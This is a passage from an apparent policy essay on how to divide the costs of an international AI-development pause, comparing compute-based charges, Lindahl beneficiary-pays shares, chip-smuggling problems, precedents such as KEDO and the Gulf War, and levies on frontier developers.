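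The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers are a closer match. Contributions depend on how much oil each contributor received, so those whose trade creates the risk of a spill pay for the damage (IOPC Funds, 2025). One of the funds also has a minimum charge. A member state that received less than a million tonnes must pay for the shortfall, and ten states received less than that in 2024 (IOPC Funds, *Contributing oil received in the calendar year 2024*, 2026). A compute-based fund would need a similar minimum for every party to pay, since many states have almost no AI chips.

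### Objections from climate ethics

Philosophers have debated for decades whether the "contributor pays" principle is a fair way to divide the costs of climate change. The three standard objections to the principle are much weaker when it is applied to AI.

AI developers cannot plead ignorance of the risks, as industrial countries can for the coal they burned before anyone understood its effect on the climate. It seems unfair to charge those countries for harm they could not have foreseen, but Scher and colleagues collect warnings from AI developers themselves. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Almost all of the compute is also recent. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson, reports that total capacity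 has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips added in the last three years make up 97 per cent of the total.

The companies gave these warnings in public, which weakens any claim by governments that only the companies knew. Another excuse is that someone else would have built the technology anyway, which Elon Musk has given as his reason for taking part. That may explain why no company stopped alone, but it does not justify exempting the builders from the cost once everyone has agreed to stop.

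Many of the people who caused past emissions are dead, and their descendants ask why they should pay. This objection doesn't apply to frontier AI, because the people who built it are alive and many still run the same companies. But an American nurse could still ask why her taxes should fund compensation based on chips that Google bought. Her government can answer that it allowed the build-up and taxed the proceeds, or it can pass the bill on to the companies.

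Charging states by their computing power would mostly avoid a problem with charging them by their emissions, which is that some large emitters are poor and need cheap energy to develop. Rich countries hold most AI computing power. The United States would also pay a larger share of its income than China, which is poorer. The American bill of $72 billion would be 0.23 per cent of projected GDP for 2026, and China's bill of $10 billion would be 0.05 per cent. The problem would remain to some extent for middle-income countries that host other countries' data centres.

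A more serious problem is that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, but Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. On that estimate, China is close to the frontier, so a charge on compute would understate its contribution to the danger. US export controls also reduce China's share of compute by limiting the chips it can buy, so they would lower China's payment and raise that of the United States.

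### How the measure changes the bill

No international body keeps an official count of AI chips, so a fund would have to start from estimates. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where the chips are. Ho Ying-chen (2026) explains in the Taiwanese report *US alone holds over 70 per cent of global AI compute* that Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so its trade data show where most of them go. Epoch AI adds the chips that China makes itself.

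Ownership figures are based on chip sellers' revenues, company statements and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent. Google alone held about a quarter. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates China's share at about an eighth.

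| What the fund counts | US bill ($bn) | China's bill ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the country, acquired since 2022 | 72 | about 10 |
| Compute newly acquired in the first half of 2026 | 78 | – |
| Number of chips, whatever their power | – | about 18 |
| Compute that the country's companies own, end of 2025 | at least 71 | just over 5 |
| The same, measured by electrical power | – | about 11 |
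| Compute that its companies can use, including smuggled and rented chips | – | about 12.5 |
| Large clusters in the country, May 2025 | about 75 | 15 |

The American bill hardly changes, but China's varies more than threefold. Part of the difference comes from the unit of measurement. Epoch AI converts each chip into H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds at a standard type of calculation, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. China relies more on weaker chips, and Ho reports that its share is 18 per cent by number but only 10 per cent by computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures ownership in gigawatts, which gives China about 11 per cent, roughly double its share of computing power. H100 equivalents are the fairest of these units, although a chip's peak speed can overstate its performance in practice.

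Another difficulty is that direct evidence about individual sites, which is the easiest for an inspector to check, covers only a minority of chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's list of more than 60 giant data centres represents about 27 per cent of deployed compute. For China, economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available cluster data as a lower bound.

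A fund would also have to choose whether to charge states for installed chips or for new purchases. Charging for new purchases would raise the American bill by $6 billion and discourage further building, but there would be less to charge for if the pause reduced demand for chips. Installed compute is a steadier basis for charges and better reflects what each state has already built.

Training is the use of compute most directly linked to the risk, and a charge on it would fall almost entirely on two countries. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, attributes nearly all frontier training compute to the United States and China. Most AI compute is probably used for other work, since Epoch AI estimates that the top frontier developers do not use the majority of it. Google and Meta, for instance, run large numbers of AI chips to choose advertisements and posts. The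 contributor-pays rule therefore supports charging for training, but developers publish too little about their training runs for a fund to rely on, and the same chips can switch between jobs. A count of all installed chips is cruder but much easier to verify.

### One data centre, three possible payers

Chips often sit in one country, belong to a company from another and serve customers in a third. For example, an American cloud company might own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese AI developer. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains that such rentals of restricted chips are generally legal if neither the owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Fortune (2025) relayed a report of Chinese engineers flying to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build models there and take them home.

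If the data centre held 1 per cent of the world's compute, the charge on it would be $1 billion a year. Suppose the pause also cost $1 billion a year in lost income from the centre: $700 million in rent for the American owner, $200 million in profits for the Chinese tenant, and $100 million in taxes, wages and electricity sales for Malaysia. The fund would compensate all three states in full.

| Who pays the charge | United States, net ($m) | China, net ($m) | Malaysia, net ($m) |
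|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | +700 | +200 | −900 |
| Owner's home state | −300 | +200 | +100 |
| User's home state | +700 | −800 | +100 |

Charging the host country would be perverse, since Malaysia would pay $900 million a year, mostly to compensate the United States for American chips. The same centre in the United Arab Emirates would add $1 billion to that country's bill, which is only $574 million in total under the UN scale. Gulf states could fairly object that the US government has considerable influence over these chips too. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes how it supported Microsoft's 2024 partnership with the Emirati company G42 while restricting chip exports.

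Charging the tenant who uses the chips fits the "contributor pays" principle best, because the tenant decides what to train. But tenants change, and cloud companies keep their customer lists confidential. Ownership is easier to establish, and the owner's home state can tax the company that receives most of the rent. The fund could count the chips through inspections in the host country and then bill the owner's home state.

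Shipping shows the risk of charging states according to where owners register their assets. More than 55 per cent of the world's merchant fleet sails under an open flag, that of a country that registers foreign-owned ships, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) lists Panama, Liberia, Malta, the Bahamas and the Marshall Islands among the ten largest flags. Charging these countries by tonnage is tolerable when the IMO's whole assessment is £36 million. If compensation for a pause ran to billions, chip owners would have a strong incentive to register in a country that paid nothing.

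A rule based on the ultimate parent company would stop the simplest version of this, but it would not settle every case. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald reports that Alibaba also lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Ownership does not settle who has control, either. Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's headquarters nor its production site is enough to establish that a government controls the activity.

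### Why the fund might move no money

Whichever measure the fund uses, charging by compute has an awkward consequence. Let k be a state's share of world compute and L the world's total loss from the pause. If losses are proportional to compute, the state loses kL. A fund that repays a fraction f of every loss gives the state fkL and needs fL in total, of which the state pays its share k. Therefore

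net position = fkL − kfL = 0

The United States would lose $72 billion, pay $72 billion into the fund and receive $72 billion from it. For China, each figure would be $10 billion. Every state would bear its own loss, as it would without a fund, regardless of the fund's size or how generous its compensation was. The same would happen under any rule that charges states in proportion to their losses.

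Committed supporters of the contributor-pays principle might welcome this outcome, because the states that created the risk would bear the cost of stopping. On that reasoning, the principle is an argument against compensation rather than a way to finance it. A fund meant to persuade a reluctant AI power to stop will fail, because that state will lose as much as it would without the fund.

The fund could still act as insurance. Two states with equal compute might expect equal losses, but one might lose twice as much because its companies had just built data centres for training. The fund would then move money from the luckier state to the other, though neither would gain on average.

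Losses are unlikely to follow compute exactly. A country with few AI chips would still lose the growth that better AI might have brought. The Netherlands and Japan, which Curl names along with the United States as dominating the AI hardware supply chain, could lose sales out of proportion to the compute they host. Let a be the fraction of total losses that follows compute, and v a state's share of the remaining losses. Then

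net position = (1 − a) × (v − k) × F

where F is the size of the fund. A state gains if it has a larger share of the other losses than of compute. The table assumes that the other losses follow GDP, which gives the United States 25.7 per cent of them and China 16.7 per cent.

| Losses that follow compute | United States, net ($bn) | China, net ($bn) | Rest of the world, net ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
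| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | −11.6 | +1.7 | +9.9 |
| 50% | −23.2 | +3.4 | +19.8 |
| 0% | −46.3 | +6.7 | +39.6 |

In the 50 per cent case, the United States would lose $48.9 billion from the pause, more than any other country, and then pay the others a net $23.2 billion, so it would be better off with no fund.

The transfers reverse if losses are more concentrated than compute. This could happen because a pause would stop frontier training but not the use of existing models, and most countries outside the United States and China do little frontier training. Suppose the United States bore 80 per cent of the losses, China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 5 per cent. The United States would then gain $8 billion a year and China $5 billion, while the rest of the world paid $13 billion. Nobody has good enough estimates of the losses to tell which case is more realistic, so states could agree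 to pay in proportion to their compute without knowing which of them would be net payers.

### Hidden chips and a fixed date

Smuggling already distorts the count of each state's computing power. Epoch AI estimates its scale by tracing chips as they leave legitimate supply chains and by studying the market for them inside China. Combining the two methods, it estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the time, so counting the smuggled chips would raise China's ownership share from about 5 to about 8 per cent. China's bill would rise by $3.3 billion at the median, and by $1.5 billion to $8 billion across the range.

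Even the seller can lose track of its chips. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and, by Grunewald's account, could not find about 50,000 of at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces other restricted chips to Chinese universities and to shipments through Southeast Asia. Trade records can expose some of these shipments. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

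A compute charge would give states another reason to hide chips, but a fairly weak one. Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026, so raising $100 billion a year would mean charging about $2,300 for each, or roughly 7 per cent of what an H100 cost in 2025. Wanting to keep training in secret is a much stronger motive. If the fund also paid compensation in proportion to compute, each state's charges and compensation would cancel out, so it would gain nothing by misreporting its chips. If compensation depended on compute but payments depended on income, governments would have a reason to overstate how many chips they have.

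A fixed reference date before the pause would prevent some manipulation. For major claims, the oil spill funds base contributions on the oil each contributor received in the year before the incident, so no contributor can lower its share afterwards. A compensation fund could likewise charge states for the chips their companies owned on, for example, the last day of the year before negotiations began. Selling chips or transferring them to a foreign subsidiary after that date would not lower a state's share.

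Governments have to choose a date that has already passed when they announce it. If they knew the date in advance, they could delay purchases or have companies reorganise on paper to reduce their bills. Delay would be effective because compute is growing rapidly. If a state with 10 per cent of world compute bought nothing for a year while everyone else's total grew 3.3-fold, its share would fall to about 3 per cent and its bill would fall by almost $7 billion. Few governments would give up a year of AI growth for that saving, but many might delay the paperwork for new purchases.

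A count on a fixed date would miss chips that a state had already hidden, so the agreement would need to charge for them retrospectively when inspectors found them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses technology for verifying where chips are, which would help more with new chips than with those that have already disappeared. The shares would also go out of date if a pause lasted for decades, because some states would be paying for chips they had scrapped long before, while others might have built large new data centres for permitted uses. The fund could revise the shares every few years using the agency's own inspection records, but this would give states a reason to manipulate the next count.

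## Should the states that gain safety pay those that give up AI development?

A charge on compute would leave the AI powers bearing most of their own losses, so it would give them little reason to stop. Under the opposite approach, "beneficiary pays", the states that a pause makes safer would pay, on the principle that those who gain from a measure should bear its cost.

Under the economic version of the principle, each state pays in proportion to what it would be willing to pay for the pause, so that every payer ends up better off. Under the moral version, a state that gains from a measure has a duty to help fund it. A government could accept the economic version as a good bargain and still deny that it has any moral duty to pay.

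### Charging by willingness to pay

A lower risk of AI catastrophe is a public good. Japan's safety doesn't reduce Brazil's, and a state that refuses to pay would still benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* lists national defence and fire protection among the public goods that governments almost everywhere help to provide. Countries fund these through taxes, but there is no world government to tax states for a pause, so states would have to agree on how much each pays.

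The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 that people should pay for a public good in proportion to what it is worth to them. Suppose a flood wall costs $300 and protects two houses, and that it is worth $600 to one owner and $300 to the other. Lindahl's rule charges them $200 and $100. Each pays a third of what the wall is worth to them, and both gain. If W is a state's willingness to pay for the pause, its Lindahl share is

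s = W ÷ (the sum of every state's W)

As long as that sum is larger than the fund, no state pays more than the pause is worth to it. This matters because states are free to refuse the agreement.

To estimate W, economists use the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. A value of $10 million means, for example, that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a danger that would probably kill one of them. If the pause lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by Δp, a state with N people and a value of statistical life v should be willing to pay roughly

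W = Δp × v × N

The risk reduction Δp is the same for every state, so it cancels out of the shares. Governments that agreed on an estimate of Δp would get the same shares whether the estimate was high or low.

The value v differs between countries because richer people can pay more for safety. Economists often assume that v is proportional to y^ε, where y is income per head and ε, the income elasticity, measures how fast v rises with income. If ε is 1, people with twice the income are willing to pay twice as much for the same safety. Then v × N is proportional to income per head times population, which is national income, so Lindahl shares equal GDP shares. The United States would pay $25.7 billion a year into the illustrative fund and China $16.7 billion, the same as under the GDP rule.

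The justification is different, though. Japan would be paying $3.6 billion a year to protect its own people, which gives its finance minister a reason to pay that the ability-to-pay rule could not.

If ε is not 1, the shares can change greatly. For example, two states, R and P, could each have an economy of $8 trillion, with R having 100 million people with an average income of $80,000 and P having 800 million with an average income of $10,000. With ε at 0.5, a resident of R values safety √8, or about 2.83, times as much as a resident of P. Weighted by this value, R's population counts as 283 million and P's as 800 million, so P pays 74 per cent of the fund. The last column of the table applies the same formula to China and the United States, using projected 2026 GDP and populations of about 1.41 billion and 348 million.

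| ε | State R pays ($bn) | State P pays ($bn) | China's bill for each $1 the US pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 88.9 | $4.05 |
| 0.5 | 26.1 | 73.9 | $1.62 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | $0.65 |
| 1.5 | 73.9 | 26.1 | $0.26 |
| 2 | 88.9 | 11.1 | $0.10 |

In the top row, the poor state owes eight times as much as the rich one because that row uses the same dollar value for every life. Equal values sound egalitarian, but using them means assuming that a farm worker earning $10,000 a year would spend as much on safety as someone earning $80,000.

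Published estimates of ε fall on both sides of 1. China and the United States would pay equal amounts at an ε of about 0.76, so the seemingly technical choice of ε would decide which rival paid more, and each could cite economists who support its preferred figure. A fund's best option is probably to set ε at 1, which is defensible given the uncertain evidence and uses GDP figures that governments already have.

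### What the safety is worth

The shares don't show whether safety is worth its total price. The fullest attempt to put a price on AI safety is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, the US lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when people cut back their activity to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

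Jones then asks how much a country should spend if spending only partly works. His baseline makes these assumptions:

- Without any spending, there is a 1 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction, and the danger arrives once, after ten years.
- Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. A full year's GDP would remove half of the part that spending can eliminate.
- A life is worth about 180 years of average consumption, and people discount the future by 1 per cent a year.
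- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. The figure falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, and to 5.9 per cent if spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 per cent if people also care modestly about one future generation. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including an initial risk from zero to 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

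In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said a reasonable minimum would be 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. At that rate, the United States alone would spend three times the illustrative fund.

These recommendations look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, using his figure of $85,000 for GDP per head. In the baseline, this spending reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. In his model, Jones appears to compare the value of a whole remaining life with one year of spending, although the spending lasts ten. If all ten years were counted, even the first dollar of baseline spending would return less than a dollar's worth of safety.

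That step does not affect the estimate of what safety is worth, which matters more for a compensation fund. Jones models spending that removes risk slowly and expensively, whereas a pause might remove a lot of risk for much less. If people everywhere valued their lives at the American multiple of income, about 118 times GDP per head, the illustrative fund would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly risk of extinction by about seven in a million. A government that believed a pause would prevent a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe each year would be paying far less than that safety was worth.

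A pause would also delay any health benefits from AI, and the calculation should count those losses. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. If better AI would have cut deaths by 1 per cent, each year of delay would lose as many lives, on average, as a 75-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. That is ten times the break-even figure for the fund. Jones notes that his earlier work reached a similar conclusion, that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers mortality. A government that expects large benefits from AI medicine could therefore accept every step of the calculation and still decide that a pause is worth nothing to it.

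Jones considers only the United States, but his model has an implication for how countries would share the cost. It assumes that the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, so a person who consumes twice as much would give up at least four times as many dollars for the same safety. That corresponds to an ε of 2 or more, the bottom row of the table, where China pays 10 cents for each dollar the United States pays.

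Calculations like these can make safety look valuable without counting the far future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, even if the interests of distant generations are left out. This helps the case for a compensation fund, because finance ministries routinely use cost-benefit analysis and few have a view on the moral weight of people in the distant future.

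### Does a gain create a duty to pay?

Philosophers developed the moral version of beneficiary pays mostly for climate change and historical injustice, and it differs from the version a pause would need. Page (2012), in *Give it up for climate change*, argues that the states benefiting most from the activities that cause climate change should pay most to prevent it. He calls the most plausible form of this principle "unjust enrichment". The benefit he means comes from the harmful activity, so a coal-powered economy owes money because coal made it rich, regardless of how much it would gain from a stable climate.

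Applied to AI, Page's principle would charge the countries that frontier AI has enriched. Their bills would be similar to those under contributor pays, with the United States paying far more than any other country. A fund would need a different argument to charge Japan or Nigeria for the safety they gain.

The same problem arises with the most detailed defence of the principle. In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, Butt gives the example of a woman who leaves £1,000 for a gardener to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy of hers switches the instructions, and the gardener cuts her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour, who is away and unaware of this, had also wanted a peacock and had meant to pay £1,000 for it. Butt thinks the neighbour should give the woman the £1,000, because keeping it would mean taking advantage of a wrong that someone else did to her.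 He admits that the example divides audiences sharply.

Butt's argument requires a victim of wrongdoing. A state that stops training dangerous AI systems has lost something, but nobody has wronged it. Philosophers who defend the beneficiary-pays principle want the money to go to the people harmed by the activity, while a compensation fund would send much of it to the states that were carrying out the activity.

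In his closing pages, Butt discusses a problem closer to the case of a pause. The philosopher David Hume raised it when he fought a bill for repairs that a contractor had made to his house without his consent. Hume argued that if unrequested benefits created debts, tradesmen could repair whatever they liked in Edinburgh and charge the owners. Butt agrees that the law should not enforce such bills. But he imagines a troop of Girl Guides who clean up a local park and then ask residents for donations. If a resident agrees that she benefited and that the work was a burden on the Guides, Butt sees some moral reason for her to pay, though perhaps not enough to create an obligation.

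A state that halted its AI programme and then billed other states would be like Hume's contractor, who charged him for work he had not ordered. Under an agreement, states would negotiate the payments before anyone stopped. A state that signed would have asked for the service, and its duty to pay would come from its promise. The safety it gained would affect how much it was sensible to promise, but would not itself create that duty.

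A state could refuse to sign and still enjoy the safety a pause brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes contributing resources to a shared benefit from accepting constraints, such as limits on pollution. A pause involves both. The United States and China would contribute mostly by accepting constraints. Japan has little frontier development to give up, so paying into the fund may be the main way for it to do its part. The unfairness of free riding is probably the best moral argument for charging the states that gain, but it does not support compensating an AI power in full. Its own citizens would be safer too, so it also owes a contribution, and bearing some of its loss is a natural way to make one.

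Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, combines several principles and gives benefit a smaller role. He argues that polluters should generally pay, but that those who could not have known they were doing harm should pay only up to the amount they gained from it. The rich should cover the rest, and those whose wealth came from damaging the climate should pay a larger share.

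In Caney's account, the costs left over after polluters pay include those from the emissions of people now dead, climate change with natural causes, and the emissions that poor people need to escape poverty. Frontier AI has almost nothing comparable, so under Caney's scheme its builders would pay most of the bill and Japan would pay little.

Caney answers people who say they should not pay for a problem they did not cause. In his climate example, the burden has to fall on someone blameless, whether the rich, the poor or future victims, and the rich have the weakest grounds for complaint. With AI, the states that built the systems could pay instead, so his argument applies only if they refuse to stop at their own expense. Other countries would then have to choose between paying them and living with the danger. They might reasonably pay, but they would be doing so because the AI powers are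 strong, which is a poor reason to call the arrangement fair.

Other philosophers dispute the beneficiary-pays principle even in the cases it was made for. Huseby, in *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015), calls it implausible both for climate change and in general, and concludes that it should be abandoned. Barry and Kirby, in *Scepticism about beneficiary pays*, critically examine the sceptics' arguments and note that defenders often apply the principle only where victims cannot get compensation from those who harmed them. A pause might meet that condition in practice, because no court could make a superpower pay. Even so, the defenders' reasoning would direct the money to people harmed by AI.

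The case for making beneficiaries pay therefore rests mainly on the economic version of the principle. This version needs no theory of debt, because it depends only on whether the pause is worth more to each country's people than the charge. But governments would have good reasons not to be truthful about this.

### Understated gains and real doubts

In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson pointed out the basic weakness of Lindahl's scheme: only the payers know what a public good is worth to them, and if their charge depends on the value they report, each gains by understating it. In the two-state example with ε at 1, suppose State R reports a tenth of its true gain. Its share falls from 50 per cent to 9.1 per cent, saving it $40.9 billion a year, and its people remain just as safe.

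A state that understates its gain too much normally risks losing the good, because the reported gains may no longer cover the cost. An AI pause would carry little of this risk, because states can understate their gains more safely when the total gain far exceeds the cost. If the pause lowered the yearly risk of extinction by one percentage point, the world's true gain would be about $145 trillion a year on the American valuation of life. Every government could report a thousandth of its real gain and the total would still exceed $100 billion.

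Economists have designed charges under which each participant does best by reporting truthfully how much it values a public good. In the best-known designs, a participant pays extra when its report changes the outcome for others. These schemes usually collect more or less than the good costs, and participants can defeat them by coordinating their reports, which would be easy for allied governments.

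A simpler remedy is for the fund to calculate each state's gain from its GDP and a fixed ε, instead of asking governments to report it. No government can then reduce its bill by pretending to be less worried. This is the strongest practical case for GDP shares as an approximation to beneficiary pays, but the shares no longer reflect real differences in what governments believe.

Those differences are large. Suppose two states with equal GDP use their own estimates, and one thinks a pause would lower the yearly risk by 1 percentage point while the other thinks 0.1. True Lindahl shares are then $90.9 billion for the worried state and $9.1 billion for the sceptical one. If the sceptical state is an AI power, it will also demand more compensation, because it expects to benefit less from stopping.

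Governments could instead adopt an expert panel's estimate. A moderately sceptical state would have little reason to object, since the break-even risk for its contribution is so low. If states paid in proportion to GDP, a government that accepted only a hundredth of the panel's 1-point estimate would still value the pause at about 14 times its payment, leaving aside what AI might do for health. A government that thinks a pause does no good or makes things worse, perhaps because a rival would cheat, would be harder to persuade. It would consider any charge too high, and being classed as a beneficiary under a formula would not change its mind.

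The gains may also be unequal. Extinction would threaten every country alike, but AI could also give its leading developer military power over others. When the leading AI power stops, its rivals gain extra security and its close allies may lose some. China would gain more than its GDP share from an American halt, as would the US from a Chinese one. A fund could not reliably estimate these strategic gains, and governments would keep their own estimates secret.

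### Paying those who created the danger

Many people would see payments to AI powers as a ransom. On this view, the United States and China have imposed a risk on everyone else without permission, and those at risk should not have to pay them to stop. Payments could also give other countries a reason to start building dangerous systems, so that they too would be compensated for stopping.

Limiting compensation to frontier programmes that existed by a fixed past date, like the one for a charge on compute, would mostly solve the imitation problem, because a country that started a programme afterwards would receive nothing. This would work less well if states expected a later agreement on another dangerous technology.

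The objection about fairness is harder to answer. Supporters of payment can argue that frontier development was legal, that foreign customers wanted its products, and that many who would lose from a pause, such as construction workers at data centres, had no say in the decision to race. They can also argue that, as with the fireworks factory, paying for a closure can be worthwhile even if the owner does not deserve the money.

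These replies justify some compensation, but they give the least support to compensating companies for the profits they hoped to make from the dangerous systems. A fund could reasonably cover workers, local governments and stranded data centres more generously than expected profits. Lindahl shares also weaken the objection somewhat, because the AI powers pay as beneficiaries too. With ε at 1, the United States and China together would contribute 42 per cent of the money.

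### Four deals that asked the gainers to pay

Governments have occasionally tried to make the states that gain from a measure pay for it. The four deals below show who paid when the beneficiaries did the bargaining, though none of them used Lindahl's formula.

| Deal | Cost | Who paid, or agreed to pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1990–91 | About $61 billion in extra US military costs | Saudi Arabia $16.8bn, Kuwait $16.1bn, Japan $10.0bn, Germany $6.6bn, United Arab Emirates $4.1bn, South Korea $0.4bn, United States about $7bn | Allies paid almost everything they had pledged |
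| Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization, 1995–2006 | $4.6 billion planned for two reactors, plus fuel oil | South Korea about $1.5bn, Japan $0.5bn, United States $0.4bn, European Union $0.12bn | Plutonium freeze lasted about eight years, then the deal collapsed |
| Rhine chlorides convention, 1976 | 132 million French francs for the first phase | Netherlands 34%, France 30%, West Germany 30%, Switzerland 6% | Long delays, a change of method and a dispute over refunds |
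| Yasuní oil proposal, 2007–13 | $3.6 billion requested | Voluntary donors deposited about $13 million | Ecuador cancelled the plan and drilled |

**The Gulf War.** After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States led the military campaign to expel it and asked its allies to cover the cost. They paid about 88 per cent. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait paid more than half of the total, although they had only about 1 per cent of the payers' combined GDP. Iraq had occupied Kuwait and was threatening Saudi Arabia, so their payments reflected the danger they faced much more than their income.

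Japan and Germany were less exposed, and they paid only after strong pressure from Washington. Japan, which imported much of its oil from the Gulf, raised taxes to fund its contribution. It received little gratitude, and Kuwait left it out of the newspaper advertisements thanking the countries that had liberated Kuwait.

The case suggests that governments could raise large sums for a pause. Allies raised $54 billion within about two years, well over $100 billion in today's money. But this was for a single campaign against a visible enemy, and the country asking for money was also protecting the largest payers. A pause fund would need comparable sums every year to prevent something that many governments doubt will happen.

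**North Korea's reactors.** In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for two nuclear reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the reactors were running. The United States, which had negotiated the deal, set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) with South Korea and Japan to deliver the reactors. South Korea agreed to pay 70 per cent of their cost and Japan about $1 billion, so the neighbours with most to fear from North Korea's weapons paid most of the bill. The US paid mainly for the oil, and reluctance in Congress often delayed deliveries.

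The deal with North Korea is the closest of the four to paying a state to give up a dangerous technology. The freeze stopped plutonium production at North Korea's main site while it lasted. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a different route to a bomb. KEDO then stopped delivering oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. KEDO ended the construction project in 2006, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon that October.

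Paying in instalments limited the payers' losses, as they had spent well under the full cost of the reactors, but it could not make North Korea honour the deal. The freeze covered only the programme that inspectors could see, so the payers were buying less safety than they believed. Payers in an AI pause could likewise compensate a state for closing its declared data centres while it trained models elsewhere.

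**Salt in the Rhine.** French state-owned potash mines in Alsace dumped large amounts of salt into the Rhine. The Netherlands, at the mouth of the river, suffered most because it used the water for drinking and for greenhouse crops. Under the 1976 convention, the Dutch agreed to pay France 44.9 million francs, or 34 per cent of the cost of reducing the pollution. This was slightly more than France's own share of 39.6 million francs, even though everybody knew that the French mines were causing the harm.

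The money did not bring quick results. France planned to inject the salt deep underground, and people in Alsace objected so strongly that the convention came into force only in 1985. In 1991 the parties switched to storing salt on land when the river's salt level was high. The mines were in decline by then and needed less storage than the parties had paid for in advance. The Netherlands asked for money back, and an arbitration tribunal settled the accounts in 2004. The Dutch invoked the "polluter pays" principle, but the tribunal did not regard it as part of general international law.

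If a fund pays in advance and AI companies would have slowed down anyway, for example because investment was falling, the payers would be compensating for a loss that never happened. The fund should therefore make part of each payment depend on later evidence of the actual cost, and the agreement should specify who gets any surplus.

In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil in the ground beneath Yasuní National Park, one of the most biodiverse places on Earth. In return it asked the rest of the world for $3.6 billion over 13 years, half of what it expected to earn from the oil. The whole world would have benefited from lower carbon emissions and the survival of rare species, as it would from an AI pause.

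Ecuador relied on voluntary contributions to a trust fund run by the United Nations Development Programme and did not assign each country a share. Chile gave $100,000 and Spain about $1.4 million. Germany's parliament had supported the idea, but its development minister declined to pay into the fund, partly because other countries might then ask for money to leave their own oil alone. Critics compared the offer to blackmail, and some donors doubted that a future government would keep the promise not to drill. Donors had deposited about $13 million, less than 0.4 per cent of what Ecuador had requested, when President Rafael Correa cancelled the plan in 2013, and drilling began in 2016.

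Each potential donor would have received the same climate benefit whether or not it paid, which is the problem Samuelson described. The same rate of success would bring the illustrative fund about $370 million a year. Ecuadorians turned out to value the promise more than donors had thought. In 2023, about 59 per cent of the country's voters chose to stop drilling there, with no compensation on offer.

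## Could frontier AI developers be charged instead?

Rules that divide the cost by national income, computing power or gains in safety all charge governments, and therefore taxpayers, most of whom had no part in building frontier AI. A levy on frontier developers would instead charge the businesses that created the danger.

A levy needs a base, the quantity that determines each company's bill. The base has to be easy to check and large enough to raise substantial revenue. It also has to last through the pause, because the fund would need most of its money after frontier training had stopped.

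| Levy base | Who could measure it | Who could collect it | Effect of a pause on the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Auditors and tax authorities | The developer's home state, or each customer's state | Remains while people pay for existing models |
| Profit | Auditors and tax authorities, with more disputes | The developer's home state | Could rise or vanish |
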